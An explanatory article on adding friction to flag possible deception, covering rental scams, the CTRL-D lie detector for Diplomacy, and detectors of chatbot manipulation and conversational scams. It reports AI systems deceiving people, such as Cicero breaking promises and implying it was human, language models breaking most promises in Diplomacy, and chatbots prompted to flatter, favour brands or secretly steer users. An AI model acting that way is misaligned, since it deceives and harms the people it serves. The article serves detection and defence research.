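# Deliberate friction against manipulation: flagging possible deception and slowing the decision

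## What deliberate friction means and where the idea comes from

Deliberate friction is a warning, pause or extra step added to a product to make a person reconsider before acting. Some researchers call it positive, productive or designed friction. An everyday example is the "are you sure?" box that appears before a computer deletes a file. AI researchers have begun to build such friction into assistants, and banks use it against fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion the year before. Most victims never report, and the agency estimates that the true cost for 2024 was as much as $195.9 billion.

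A fake rental listing is one place to add friction. The scammer copies an advertisement for a real home, changes the contact details, sets the rent below the market and asks for a deposit to "hold" the place. The FTC counted nearly 65,000 reports of rental scams between January 2020 and June 2025, with a median reported loss of $1,000. Suppose a scammer messages a student who is looking for a flat, offers a very good price and says the deposit has to arrive today because other people are interested.

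Software on the listing site could compare the rent with others nearby, detect the request for money before a viewing, and flag the message as suspicious, without yet showing the student anything. The site could then show her a warning beside the message that the rent is low, and ask whether she has been inside the home. If she goes on to pay, her bank could add a pause by holding the transfer for a few hours or making her type in how she knows the landlord. She can still send the money afterwards.

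A form of deliberate friction exists without software. Some rental scammers get a lockbox code from the real landlord's tour service and send their victims on a self-guided tour. According to the FTC, notices posted inside the homes warning about scams have alerted some people.

Delay matters because scammers use deadlines to rush people. The FTC tells consumers that scammers want them to act before they have time to think, whereas honest businesses give them time to decide. The claim about honest businesses is only a rule of thumb. A real landlord with five applicants may well let the flat to whoever pays first, and a student whose bank holds her deposit payment overnight may lose a genuine home.

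### The terms

Deception is causing someone to believe something false to influence what they do. Manipulation is broader. It means covertly steering someone's beliefs or choices towards an aim hidden from them, with or without a false statement. The fake landlord deceives, while a salesperson who mentions only the brands that pay a commission manipulates, even if everything they say about those brands is true.

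Some accounts of manipulation don't require it to be hidden. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes making someone feel guilty for what they prefer among its tactics, which can be done quite openly. A detector that looks for false statements will therefore miss a guilt trip.

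The remaining terms describe how well a set of flags sorts messages. Suppose a detector reads 100 messages, of which 5 are deceptive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | 9 | 86 | 95 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are deceptive, here 5%. This figure is invented but plausible. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 17,289 messages from the negotiation game Diplomacy, of which the senders had marked 842 (4.9%) as lies.

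Recall is the share of deceptive messages that the detector flags, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, here 4 out of 13, or about 31%. A false alarm is a flag on an honest message, and the table has nine of them. The detector wrongly flags fewer than one in ten honest messages, but its false alarms outnumber its correct flags by more than two to one because honest messages are so much more common than deceptive ones.

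### Why products lose their friction

Firms have a commercial reason to remove steps from the buying process. Unal and Park's *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023) followed an online retailer's customers over 35 months, before and after the shop introduced one-click buying. Customers who adopted it bought more often and in larger numbers, and the effect lasted. Their spending rose by 28.5% on average.

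Some of chatbots' smoothness comes from training. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Slow than Sorry* that the usual ways of steering and scoring dialogue systems favour short conversations, for example by penalising every additional turn. They also cite earlier research on why language models rarely express doubt, which showed that people had usually rejected answers admitting uncertainty in the preference ratings used for training.

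A smaller line of design research has instead added friction on purpose. İnan and colleagues trace this work from the "slow technology" that Hallnäs and Redström proposed in 2001 to later experiments with lockouts, in which a device briefly blocks input to reduce errors. For AI assistants, *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes designs that make users reason about a problem before they see the assistant's recommendation.

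*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) counts friction as productive only when it directs the user's effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply. The design team tried switching letters at random between capitals and lower case, and making the chatbot's replies shake on the screen, but dropped both ideas because they merely obstructed the user. By that standard, a bank adds productive friction when it asks the student how she knows the landlord, but not when its payment page loads slowly.

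### The FACT programme

The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) turned the worry about smooth AI into a research programme called *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT). DARPA argued that companies have an incentive to make AI pleasant to use, and that a "frictionless" experience may lead people to accept the AI's output uncritically. It believed no existing system could work out when and how to add friction to a conversation.

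DARPA issued its call in November 2023 and took responses until 14 December, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters* (2023). DARPA planned 18 months of work, starting with algorithms and feasibility studies and ending with an evaluation of proofs of concept in a military application. One winning team, at Colorado State University, announced its contract on 23 February 2024, so its work would have been due to end around August 2025.

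The programme's algorithms were meant to capture what each side of a conversation assumes and intends, assess the consequences of possible actions, and show the user hidden downsides and assumptions before a decision. DARPA gives modest sample questions, such as "Have you explored other options?"

FACT was meant for strategic planning, intelligence analysis and reconnaissance, and its concern was users who trust a machine too much, not fraud. The teams read the brief in different ways. Krishnaswamy (2024), in *DARPA FACT AIE Award*, saw the lack of friction as a problem in the model itself. On this account, language models tend to accept whatever premises they receive, even false ones, because they cannot keep track of what the other party believes. The group that worked on Diplomacy applied the idea to a human counterpart who lies. Matthew Marge, who managed FACT, still gives a commercial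 explanation. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk about a later DARPA programme, Marge (2026) said that commercial AI "optimizes for speed and utility" and that the market would not close the gap with military needs by itself.

### Five kinds of positive friction

The fullest account of the forms friction can take in a conversation came from FACT in January 2025. İnan and colleagues define positive friction as an intentional move that slows an interaction for a better long-term result. They acknowledge that the move may be unnecessary for the task and that the user may find it intrusive.

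They sort such moves into five types. In an assumption reveal, a speaker states an unspoken belief ("I assume you mean the center of town"). A reflective pause is a visible hesitation, such as saying "Let me think" or, for a robot, approaching an object slowly. Reinforcement repeats something the speaker has already said. Overspecification adds detail that nobody asked for, as when a booking assistant reads back every condition of a reservation. Probing is asking a question about the surroundings, an earlier remark or the plan. The boundaries between the types are not sharp. When ten engineering students labelled sample dialogues after a short lecture on the scheme, the best agreement between them was only moderate.

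İnan and colleagues then prompted AI assistants to use three of the types: assumption reveals, overspecification and probing. In a simulated booking service, the share of conversations that met all the customer's requirements rose from 56.4% to 62.8%. Conversations averaged 4.8 turns either way, so the gain came from what the assistant put into its turns. In a simulated household, where an agent had to find and move objects, clarifying questions raised success from 51.5% to 59.0%. Using all three types together lowered it to 46.1%, below the rate for the agent that never spoke, probably because talking used up the agent's limited number of steps.

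Another language model played the user in all of these trials. The trials show that an assistant can do a task better if it stops to check. They did not test whether people think harder after such a check, and none of the simulations included an attempt to mislead anyone.

### Honest mistakes and people who mean to deceive

Most of this work concerns unintended errors. BECAREFUL, the project behind the five types, targets AI hallucination (confident output that is false), sycophancy and misunderstanding of the user. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same project, gives an example in which a user asks a booking assistant for a park in the centre of town, but the assistant records only "park". An added classifier estimates a probability of 0.81 that the user also named an area, and this mismatch prompts the assistant to ask the user.

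With such questions, the share of turns with a fully correct record rose from 67.1% to 70.8% for one of the models tested. The same model reached 70.5% when it repaired its record silently, so asking added very little accuracy. A question could also make the user aware that the assistant had been unsure, but the experiment could not show this because its user was simulated.

The confirmation question works because the user knows what she wants. The student with the rental offer, however, does not know whether the landlord is real, and she can't find out by thinking about it longer or by asking him, since a scammer will say yes. Friction against a deceiver therefore has to send her to a source the deceiver does not control. For example, when a message seems to come from a known company, the FTC advises people to look up the company's number independently rather than call the one in the message.

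A deceiver also works against the friction. The FTC warns that callers may tell their victim not to hang up, so that the victim cannot check the story. A scammer who knows that banks hold suspicious transfers can give the student an answer to the bank's question in advance. A hallucinating assistant doesn't try to defeat the check, so evidence that friction helps people catch honest errors is only weak evidence that it protects them from fraud. If an AI assistant is itself the manipulator, its own questions protect nobody, and the warning has to come from outside it.

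### A flag that asks

Wongkamjan and colleagues brought the two concerns together. They propose to flag *possible* deception so that the person who received the offer can question it, and they state that their aim is high recall and not the best F1 score. F1 is a standard grade for detectors that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.44. If a stricter setting flagged only two messages, both deceptive, its precision would be 100% and its recall 40%, giving an F1 of 0.57. That score is higher, even though the stricter setting would miss three of the five deceptive messages.

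The better setting depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If the listing site deletes every flagged message, the detector makes the decision, and the looser setting removes nine honest listings to stop four fakes. If a flag only leads to a question, more mistakes are acceptable, because the looser setting protects two more people and the nine false alarms result only in needless questions.

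This holds only if asking the question takes little time or effort and the person can respond to it sensibly. A student who cannot tell a real landlord from a false one even after a warning will either pay anyway or start turning down honest offers. The proposal also has not yet been put into practice. The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built errs in the opposite direction from the proposal, missing most lies but seldom raising a false alarm, and they did not try it with people during a game.

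In any system of this kind, a detector gives each message a score, and a threshold sets how high the score must be to flag the message. A warning then tells the person that the message may be deceptive, a pause gives them time to check, and they make the decision. Losses at each step add up. In the table, four of the five people who received a deceptive message get a warning. If three of them read it, and two of those use the pause to check and then refuse, the system protects only two of the five, or 40%, even though the detector's recall is 80%. Nine people with honest offers get the same warning, and if three of them walk away, three real landlords lose a tenant.

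## Flagging offers that are too good to be true: the Diplomacy experiment

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested flagging possible deception in Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each run a country and try to capture more than half of the map's 34 supply centres, which count as points and let a country build more armies. Everyone starts with equal strength and the larger force always wins a disputed territory, so a player can't win without allies. Players negotiate in private, two at a time, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Their agreements aren't binding, which makes long-term trust valuable, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). A player can promise to support an ally's army and attack it on the same turn.

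Deceptive offers are easier to study in Diplomacy than in ordinary life. A player's offer often names a specific move, so researchers can compare it with the orders that player then gave and estimate what each side gained or lost. Realistic data on everyday scams are scarce, and collecting them raises privacy problems.

### Lies labelled by the liars

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected the lies for *It Takes Two to Lie* by recruiting players, from beginners to tournament veterans, for 12 games. According to the University of Maryland, there were 84 players and each game took over a month. Players sent their messages through a bot, which passed a message on only after the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. A message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie.

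Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, with a $24 bonus for winning and $10 for the most successful lies. Peskov and colleagues kept the bonus for lying small so that nobody would mark everything as a lie. The labels record what the sender intended, which an outside reader could only guess at. But they depend on players being honest about their own lies, and having to label every message may have changed what some players wrote.

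Many of the 842 lies among the 17,289 messages had nothing to do with a move. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keywords such as "support" and "attack" and found 286 about moves, less than 1.7% of all messages. In small groups of lies, players feigned loyalty, made false excuses or withheld information, and 459 lies fitted none of the categories. One player lied by claiming to be undecided.

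The players were poor at spotting lies, even in a game famous for lying. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies (20.3%), and only about a quarter of the messages they suspected were lies. A computer model that used the text of the conversation and the two players' relative strength caught 38 of the 207 lies.

The players and the model caught mostly different lies, with ten in common. Together they caught 70 of the 207, or 34%, so even a weak detector could catch many lies that a person would miss. That figure is a best case, because the players never saw the model's predictions. If they had, they would also have had to deal with its false alarms, and might have ignored some of its correct flags.

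### How CTRL-D scores an offer

Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector is called CTRL-D, short for "counterfactual RL against deception", where RL is reinforcement learning, a way of training software through rewards. It relies on Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy and negotiate with people in ordinary language. Cicero won 20 of 24 games in a trial reported in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) attributed Cicero's wins to strategy and found that it struggled with persuasion and deception. CTRL-D uses only Cicero's strategic side, to estimate how good a move is.

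In one example, Austria and Italy are allies. Austria writes that Turkey is about to attack the Austrian army in Serbia, and asks Italy to support that army while it holds its position. Austria actually wants to take Trieste, where Italy has an army.

CTRL-D first uses a language tool to convert the message into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a structured record of who does what to whom. From this record, it extracts a proposal of two orders: Italy supports Serbia, and Austria holds there.

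It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates a player's expected future reward for any board position and set of orders. CTRL-D can therefore compare the outcome if both players do as proposed with the outcome if one of them does something else. These alternatives are the "counterfactuals" in its name.

Let *R* be the recipient of the offer and *S* the sender, and let *u* be the value of the outcome to one of them. The recipient can accept the offer or stick to their own plan, for which CTRL-D uses a move that Cicero would choose. The sender can keep the promise or betray the recipient. Leaving out the board and the other five players, the three scores are:

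bait = *u*R(accept, keep) − *u*R(own plan, keep)

switch = *u*R(accept, keep) − *u*R(accept, betray)

edge = *u*S(accept, betray) − *u*S(own plan, betray)

Bait measures how much the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest. Switch measures how much worse off the recipient would be after a betrayal than under the promised outcome. Edge measures how much a sender who plans a betrayal gains when the recipient accepts.

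Wongkamjan and colleagues give the scores for Austria's offer but not the underlying values, so the table uses invented values chosen to produce the published scores.

| | Austria keeps its promise and holds | Austria betrays Italy and attacks Trieste |
|---|---|---|
| Italy accepts and supports Serbia | Italy: 0.300 | Italy: 0.198; Austria: 0.150 |
| Italy follows its own plan and attacks Vienna | Italy: 0.246 | Austria: 0.139 |

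The bait is 0.300 − 0.246 = 0.054, so the offer looks better to Italy than its own plan. The switch is 0.300 − 0.198 = 0.102, so Italy would lose nearly twice as much from a betrayal as it hoped to gain. The edge is 0.150 − 0.139 = 0.011, so Austria gains a little if Italy falls for the offer.

Austria could get positive scores without lying, because an honest ally can also make an offer that is worth accepting, leaves the recipient exposed and would reward a betrayal. The scores measure the opportunity to deceive, which a player may not take. When Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged every message whose three scores all passed set cut-offs, they got a precision of 14.0% and a recall of 42.9%. A weighted sum of the scores reached a precision of 25.0% and a recall of 21.4%.

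CTRL-D's last step is therefore a classifier that also uses the message's wording. BERT, an older language model, turns the message into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines these numbers with the three scores to estimate the probability that the message is deceptive. Its training data included 344 messages for which experts had written out the logical form of the negotiation by hand, but only 28 of these contained proposals. Software extracted the logical forms for another 1,500 messages.

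The combination did far better than the scores alone. However, Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how the same network performs on the text without the scores, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from bait, switch and edge, and how much from the wording.

### Results on the labelled lies

The main test used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared CTRL-D with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. They gave Llama the board position, the messages and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked it whether the sender was being deceptive. In another version, Llama compared each predicted order with what the sender had said, and they counted a message as deceptive if at least half the orders did not match.

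| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with a stronger text model | 76.7% | 41.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama, asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 14.7% | 6.5% | 0.090 |
| Players' own suspicions (in the two test games of Peskov and colleagues) | 25.2% | 20.3% | 0.225 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre if Russia kept its fleet busy elsewhere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word.

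When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 honest ones. Flagging the same share at random would give an average precision of 8% and recall of 45.5%, so Llama did only slightly better than chance. In one case it flagged an honest message from France because it misread a predicted order to hold an army in Munich as an attack on Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues think Llama relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions, since a player has many plausible moves and choosing an unexpected one isn't a lie.

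Giving Llama the bait, switch and edge scores raised its recall to 57.5% but lowered its precision to 8.1%, about the level of random flagging. Asking it to reason step by step while comparing orders raised recall from 6.5% to 28.8%, but precision fell to 9.4%.

The comparison is weak evidence of what a current language model could do, because Llama 3.1-8B dates from 2024 and was small even then. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose models, including smaller ones, completed whole games of Diplomacy without special training. A newer model might follow the board well enough to avoid mistakes like the one about Munich.

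CTRL-D's precision is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 flags. Of these, 19 were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to almost 100%. Lies were also more common in the test (8%) than in the full set of messages (4.9%). At the lower rate, CTRL-D's precision would be about 92% if it caught the same share of lies and wrongly flagged the same share of honest messages.

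### The lies it missed

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, the message contained no explicit proposal that CTRL-D could convert into a logical form. According to the preprint by Wongkamjan and colleagues, all 41 fell outside the keyword category for lies about moves. Without a proposed move, CTRL-D has no outcomes to compare, so it can't calculate bait, switch or edge, and the classifier can use only the message's wording.

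The other 20 missed lies had errors in their logical forms. Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected these by hand and ran CTRL-D again. It caught five more lies, raising recall from 23.8% to 30.0%. Better language software would thus have helped, but CTRL-D still missed 15 of the 20 when it had the correct proposal. Even on messages that explicitly proposed moves, the kind the researchers had designed the method for, CTRL-D caught only 41.3% of the lies, with a precision of 86.8%.

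The lies that CTRL-D handles best may also be ones that players catch relatively well. Peskov and colleagues found that both players and the researchers' computer model could detect lies that went into specifics. Half the lies that both caught contained the word "support", although that was only about five messages. Players more often missed lies that promised a long alliance, apologised at length or blamed another country for spreading false stories, and such messages need not mention a move.

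### Games with Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on data Meta had collected from an online Diplomacy site. The data covers 40,000 games and 13 million messages from people and Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies in it, so human reviewers checked flagged messages afterwards by comparing what the sender had promised with the orders they gave.

CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers judged 72.7% of the flags they checked to be correct. The version of Llama that compared orders flagged 6.6%, with a precision of 28.2%. When asked directly, Llama flagged 41.3%, which was too many to check.

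The drop from 95.0% to 72.7% is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers do not say how many of CTRL-D's flags the reviewers checked. The two figures also measure different things, because the labelled games record whether a sender meant to lie, whereas the reviewers looked for broken promises. The reviewers' test would count a player who made an honest offer and then changed their mind as deceptive, but it would miss lies about anything other than the player's own orders.

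This test also cannot measure recall, because the reviewers did not look for lies among the messages that CTRL-D did not flag, but a rough estimate is possible. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those flags were correct, so it correctly flagged about 1.0% of all messages. If 5% of messages were lies, as in the labelled games, CTRL-D caught about one in five lies, close to its recall in the main test.

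Some of the deception in these games may have come from an AI, because Cicero was one of the players. *AI Deception* (2023) documents cases in which Cicero broke agreements with people, including a promise it had never planned to keep. After being absent from one game, Cicero also gave a player an excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. CTRL-D might catch the broken promise, but it could not calculate its scores for the excuse.

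Newer AI players also break promises about moves. The language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral, which restricted them less.

### Aiming for recall and getting precision

In their February 2025 preprint, Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote that "our goal is to maximize recall", yet they defended CTRL-D's low recall by arguing that players "at least can trust CTRL-D when it flags lies".

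In the version published in July 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues kept the heading "Recall-Oriented Lie Detection for Friction" but replaced the sentence about maximising recall with the vaguer "our goal is to examine these cases". They described CTRL-D's recall as low in the preprint's conclusion but good in the published one, although the figure is still 23.8%. On the project's website, they present CTRL-D as a source of "high-precision alerts" and call the loss of recall acceptable because deception is rare and hard to identify.

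There is a reasonable case for favoring precision. Players' own suspicions are wrong about three times out of four, so a reliable flag gives them information they lack. CTRL-D would also interrupt them only 20 times in 1,000 messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that Llama's false alarm rate would make it unusable in a live game, which is hard to dispute because it flags nearly every second message.

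But this differs from the questioning flag they set out to build, because a player can treat a flag that is right 19 times out of 20 almost as a verdict. A player who learns to trust the flags may also start to trust messages without one, even though most lies would not be flagged. The experiment had no players, so it cannot show whether this would happen.

Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), who describe a later detector for the same data in *PU-Lie*, put recall first because they argue that missing a lie typically does more harm than a false alarm. Whether they are right depends on how much a missed lie and a needless warning would each harm the person concerned.

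In an appendix, Wongkamjan and colleagues report a version of CTRL-D that came closer to their original aim. It replaces BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger text model, which raises recall to 41.3% and lowers precision to 76.7%. That works out to 33 lies caught and ten false alarms, or 14 more lies and nine more false alarms than the main version. Its F1 is also higher. For a flag that is only a question, this version looks better, yet the researchers built their main argument on the one with higher precision. They could also have lowered the probability at which CTRL-D raises a flag, but they report no results for other settings.

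### No test with live players

CTRL-D processed only messages from finished games. Wongkamjan and colleagues say they hope to test whether the flags create useful friction for human players. The groups at Maryland and the University of Southern California do not appear to have published such a test since. The University of Maryland's project page lists four papers, none of which involved showing people deception flags during a game.

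In the closest experiment, reported in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave 41 people advice from Cicero during 12 live games. On each turn, a player randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The advice included no warnings that another player might be lying.

Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Although players did not follow most of the advice, those who received both kinds gained more supply centres than those who received none. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even when a player does not follow it. However, players who received only suggested messages had worse results.

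A flag might help in the same way if it made a player reconsider an offer, even when the player did not obey it. But the results for advice do not carry over directly, because a flag only casts doubt on an ally and, unlike a suggested move, leaves the player to find another plan. Experienced players rejected almost all advice, and might be just as quick to dismiss a warning about someone they had worked with for several turns.

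Another paper from the project gives a reason to be careful about telling people to trust a detector. In experiments by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024, summarised on the same University of Maryland page), people who checked factual claims using a language model's explanations worked faster than people using search results, with similar accuracy overall. But when the explanations were wrong, people trusted them too much and did worse than the baseline.

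### Offers outside the game

The three scores have rough equivalents in the rental scam. The bait is the money the student would save if the cheap flat were real, the switch is what she would lose if it were not, and the edge is the deposit the scammer would keep. A listing site can estimate the bait by comparing rents. The switch and the edge are less useful because any landlord who takes a deposit, honest or not, could run off with it.

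A scam detector would also need a way to estimate what actions are worth, as Cicero's value function does in Diplomacy. Cicero learned those values in a game with fixed rules and a known set of orders, and nothing comparable exists for renting a flat or making friends online. Wongkamjan and colleagues say this makes CTRL-D hard to apply to scams. They suggest trying other games of deception first, such as Avalon and Werewolf, provided that researchers have access to the players' actions and can estimate what those actions are worth.

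Diplomacy players also differ from the student. They know that others will lie to them, and many in the labelled games had years of practice. They negotiate with the same six opponents for the whole game, so they can compare an offer with the sender's past behaviour. The student has probably never dealt with this landlord, and a detector on the listing site may have little information beyond the messages between them.

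## Flagging scams and manipulation from the text of a conversation

A detector without a value function like Cicero's has to judge an offer by its words and their context. Recent detectors mostly use a language model for this.

### How a turn-by-turn classifier works

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a turn-by-turn classifier to catch manipulation by a chatbot. After each reply, their software sends the user's message and the chatbot's answer to a separate language model, along with definitions of five "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own interests. If the model returns the name of a pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barks and shows the user a warning.

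To test the classifier, the researchers prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to manipulate people, with one instruction for each pattern.

| Pattern | Instruction to the chatbot | Definition given to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Compliment the user's taste or instincts | Hollow flattery about the user |
| Brand bias | Describe one option warmly in two or three sentences, the other in one plain sentence | Several sentences for one option and one for the other, or much warmer adjectives |
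| Anthropomorphization | Claim a lived memory or a physical sensation | A claim to feelings, memories or lived experience |
| Sneaking | Bring in an unrequested topic as if it followed from the question | A topic the user never raised, made to look like a natural next step |
| Harmful generation | Encourage overeating on holiday, or sharing client names in a presentation | Encouraging people to ignore risks to health, safety, privacy or the environment, or stating falsehoods as fact |

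The classifier used only the definitions, with no training examples. It processed one exchange at a time, so it could not detect pressure that built up slowly over a conversation.

### Results on scripted manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 of the chatbot's replies, 30 of which were scripted manipulations. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 28 of the manipulations and five of the other replies, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 85%. Five other models caught all 30 manipulations (100% recall), but their precision ranged from 36% to 73%. The least precise of these five flagged 84 of the 90 replies.

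The researchers then used Llama 3.3 in an experiment with 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media. Each person saw 28 replies, ten of them scripted as manipulative. The classifier's average results per person were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted as manipulative | 8.73 | 1.27 | 10 |
| Scripted as neutral | 4.42 | 13.58 | 18 |
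| Total | 13.15 | 14.85 | 28 |

Recall was therefore 8.73 ÷ 10, or 87%, and precision was 8.73 ÷ 13.15, or 66%. Recall fell only a little from the first test, but the share of neutral replies wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 25%. The best of nine models on a small sample also tends to score higher there than it would on new data, which may explain part of the drop.

These figures are measured against the script, which GPT-4o did not always follow. The two lead authors independently read 150 replies without knowing which were scripted as manipulative. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted replies (88%) and in two of the 99 neutral ones (2%). A classifier that always agreed with either of them would therefore seem to miss about 1.2 of every ten scripted manipulations and raise about 0.4 false alarms per person.

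Script failures could account for nearly all of the 1.27 misses, in which case the real recall was higher than 87%. They could account for at most a small part of the 4.42 false alarms. The actual figures are unknown because the researchers did not score the classifier against the human labels.

Manipulation was also far more common in this test than it is likely to be in ordinary use. If only 5% of replies were manipulative, the same rate as lies in the Diplomacy games, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of flagged replies would be manipulative.

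### When people disagree about what counts

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried a similar approach and abandoned it. Their chatbot advises people on topics such as managing money while secretly steering them towards a harmful aim. It can use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of its replies, and a language model labelled the same replies.

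They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each call 20 out of 100 messages manipulative. If they picked at random, they would on average both flag 4 messages and both leave 64 unflagged, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is much lower than the 80% agreement because two people who each leave most messages unflagged will often agree by chance.

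The two annotators in the DISARM study agreed with each other at kappas between 0.352 and 0.486. The language model agreed with them at kappas between 0.010 and 0.106, hardly better than chance. The results of *AI Watchdog* convert to a kappa of about 0.83 between classifier and script in the first test and 0.59 in live use. The two human readers in that study had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a reply contained a dark pattern.

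Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers produced the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, the classifier's definitions closely match the chatbot's instructions. For brand bias, for example, the chatbot had to write a single plain sentence about the less favoured option, and the classifier had to look for exactly that. Smith and colleagues had to distinguish 17 tactics instead of five. They also made their chatbot subtler for the main experiment, because people in early interviews had often recognised the manipulation without help.

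A deeper difficulty is that the hidden aim behind a manipulative message may not show in the text. A chatbot that recommends a risky investment may have a secret goal or may just be giving bad advice, and the reply could be identical in both cases. The classifier in *AI Watchdog* avoided this problem because its categories describe features of the wording, such as a claim to have memories. Those features are easier to find, but a reply can have one of them without being manipulative.

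Other research suggests that people agree more when they can check facts than when they have to judge how much is too much. In the game studied in *Four Bridges* (2026), the facts are known, and three annotators agreed with a rule-based label of deception at kappas from 0.67 to 0.95, though on only 24 cases. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), the three researchers agreed fairly well on when a chatbot was policing the user's tone (kappa 0.630) but hardly at all on sycophancy (0.111). They often noticed flattery but differed on how much of it was excessive. The kappa for sycophancy was also low because they marked it as present so often, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

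People can disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) used an automated scorer to find pressure tactics in conversations between AI agents, then asked human annotators to check its findings. The annotators rejected about a third of the findings labelled as manipulation, social engineering or commitment. In one type of case, the scorer had counted making a decision visible to managers as social engineering, though many people would consider this normal office behaviour. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of the findings, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.14.

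Language models can do as well as people on some of these tasks. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two annotators read 228 reports by fraud victims and agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.68. A language model agreed with them at 0.69. But the victims wrote their reports knowing they had been cheated, while a live detector has only the fraudster's version of events. Kappa is also unstable when a category has few examples, according to the same research. This may have affected the DISARM figures too, because 100 replies leave only a few for each of 17 tactics.

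Rating a whole conversation may be easier than naming the tactic in each reply. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which DISARM builds on, people rated how manipulative 17 conversations were on a five-point scale. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.61, and a language model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.57. *CogManip* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.459 on 1,680 dialogues.

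Researchers can raise agreement scores by leaving out the hard cases. *CLAIM* (2025), which covers manipulation in courtroom dialogues, reports a kappa of 0.68 but tried to keep only dialogues on which most annotators agreed. A detector that does well on such a dataset might still fail on disputed cases, where a person would most want help.

Smith and colleagues took the flags from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan that named any tactic it would use and any hidden aim, and the interface showed these to the user. Their experiment on whether such warnings protect people therefore did not need a detector that works from text, and they describe building one as an open problem.

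### Scam detectors

Scams are easier to label than other manipulation because a scammer usually asks for money or personal details eventually, under a false identity. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026), a second annotator checked 80 conversations, and agreement measured by kappa was 0.89. The few disagreements were about the type of scam.

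Their detector is designed for scams that develop over weeks. After the first three messages, a language model writes a summary of the conversation, including who the other person claims to be and who they appear to be. The detector updates this summary every five messages, or every two if the threat seems high, and uses it to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. A separate part checks whether links, phone numbers and email addresses match the company the sender claims to represent.

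| Test conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 128 scams of eight kinds, of which a language model wrote 18 | 126 (98.4%) |
| 83 real romance frauds | 83 (100%) |
| 150 honest conversations, mostly everyday dialogue from public collections | 4 (2.7%) |
| 76 honest conversations that the researchers wrote to resemble scams | 5 (6.6%) |

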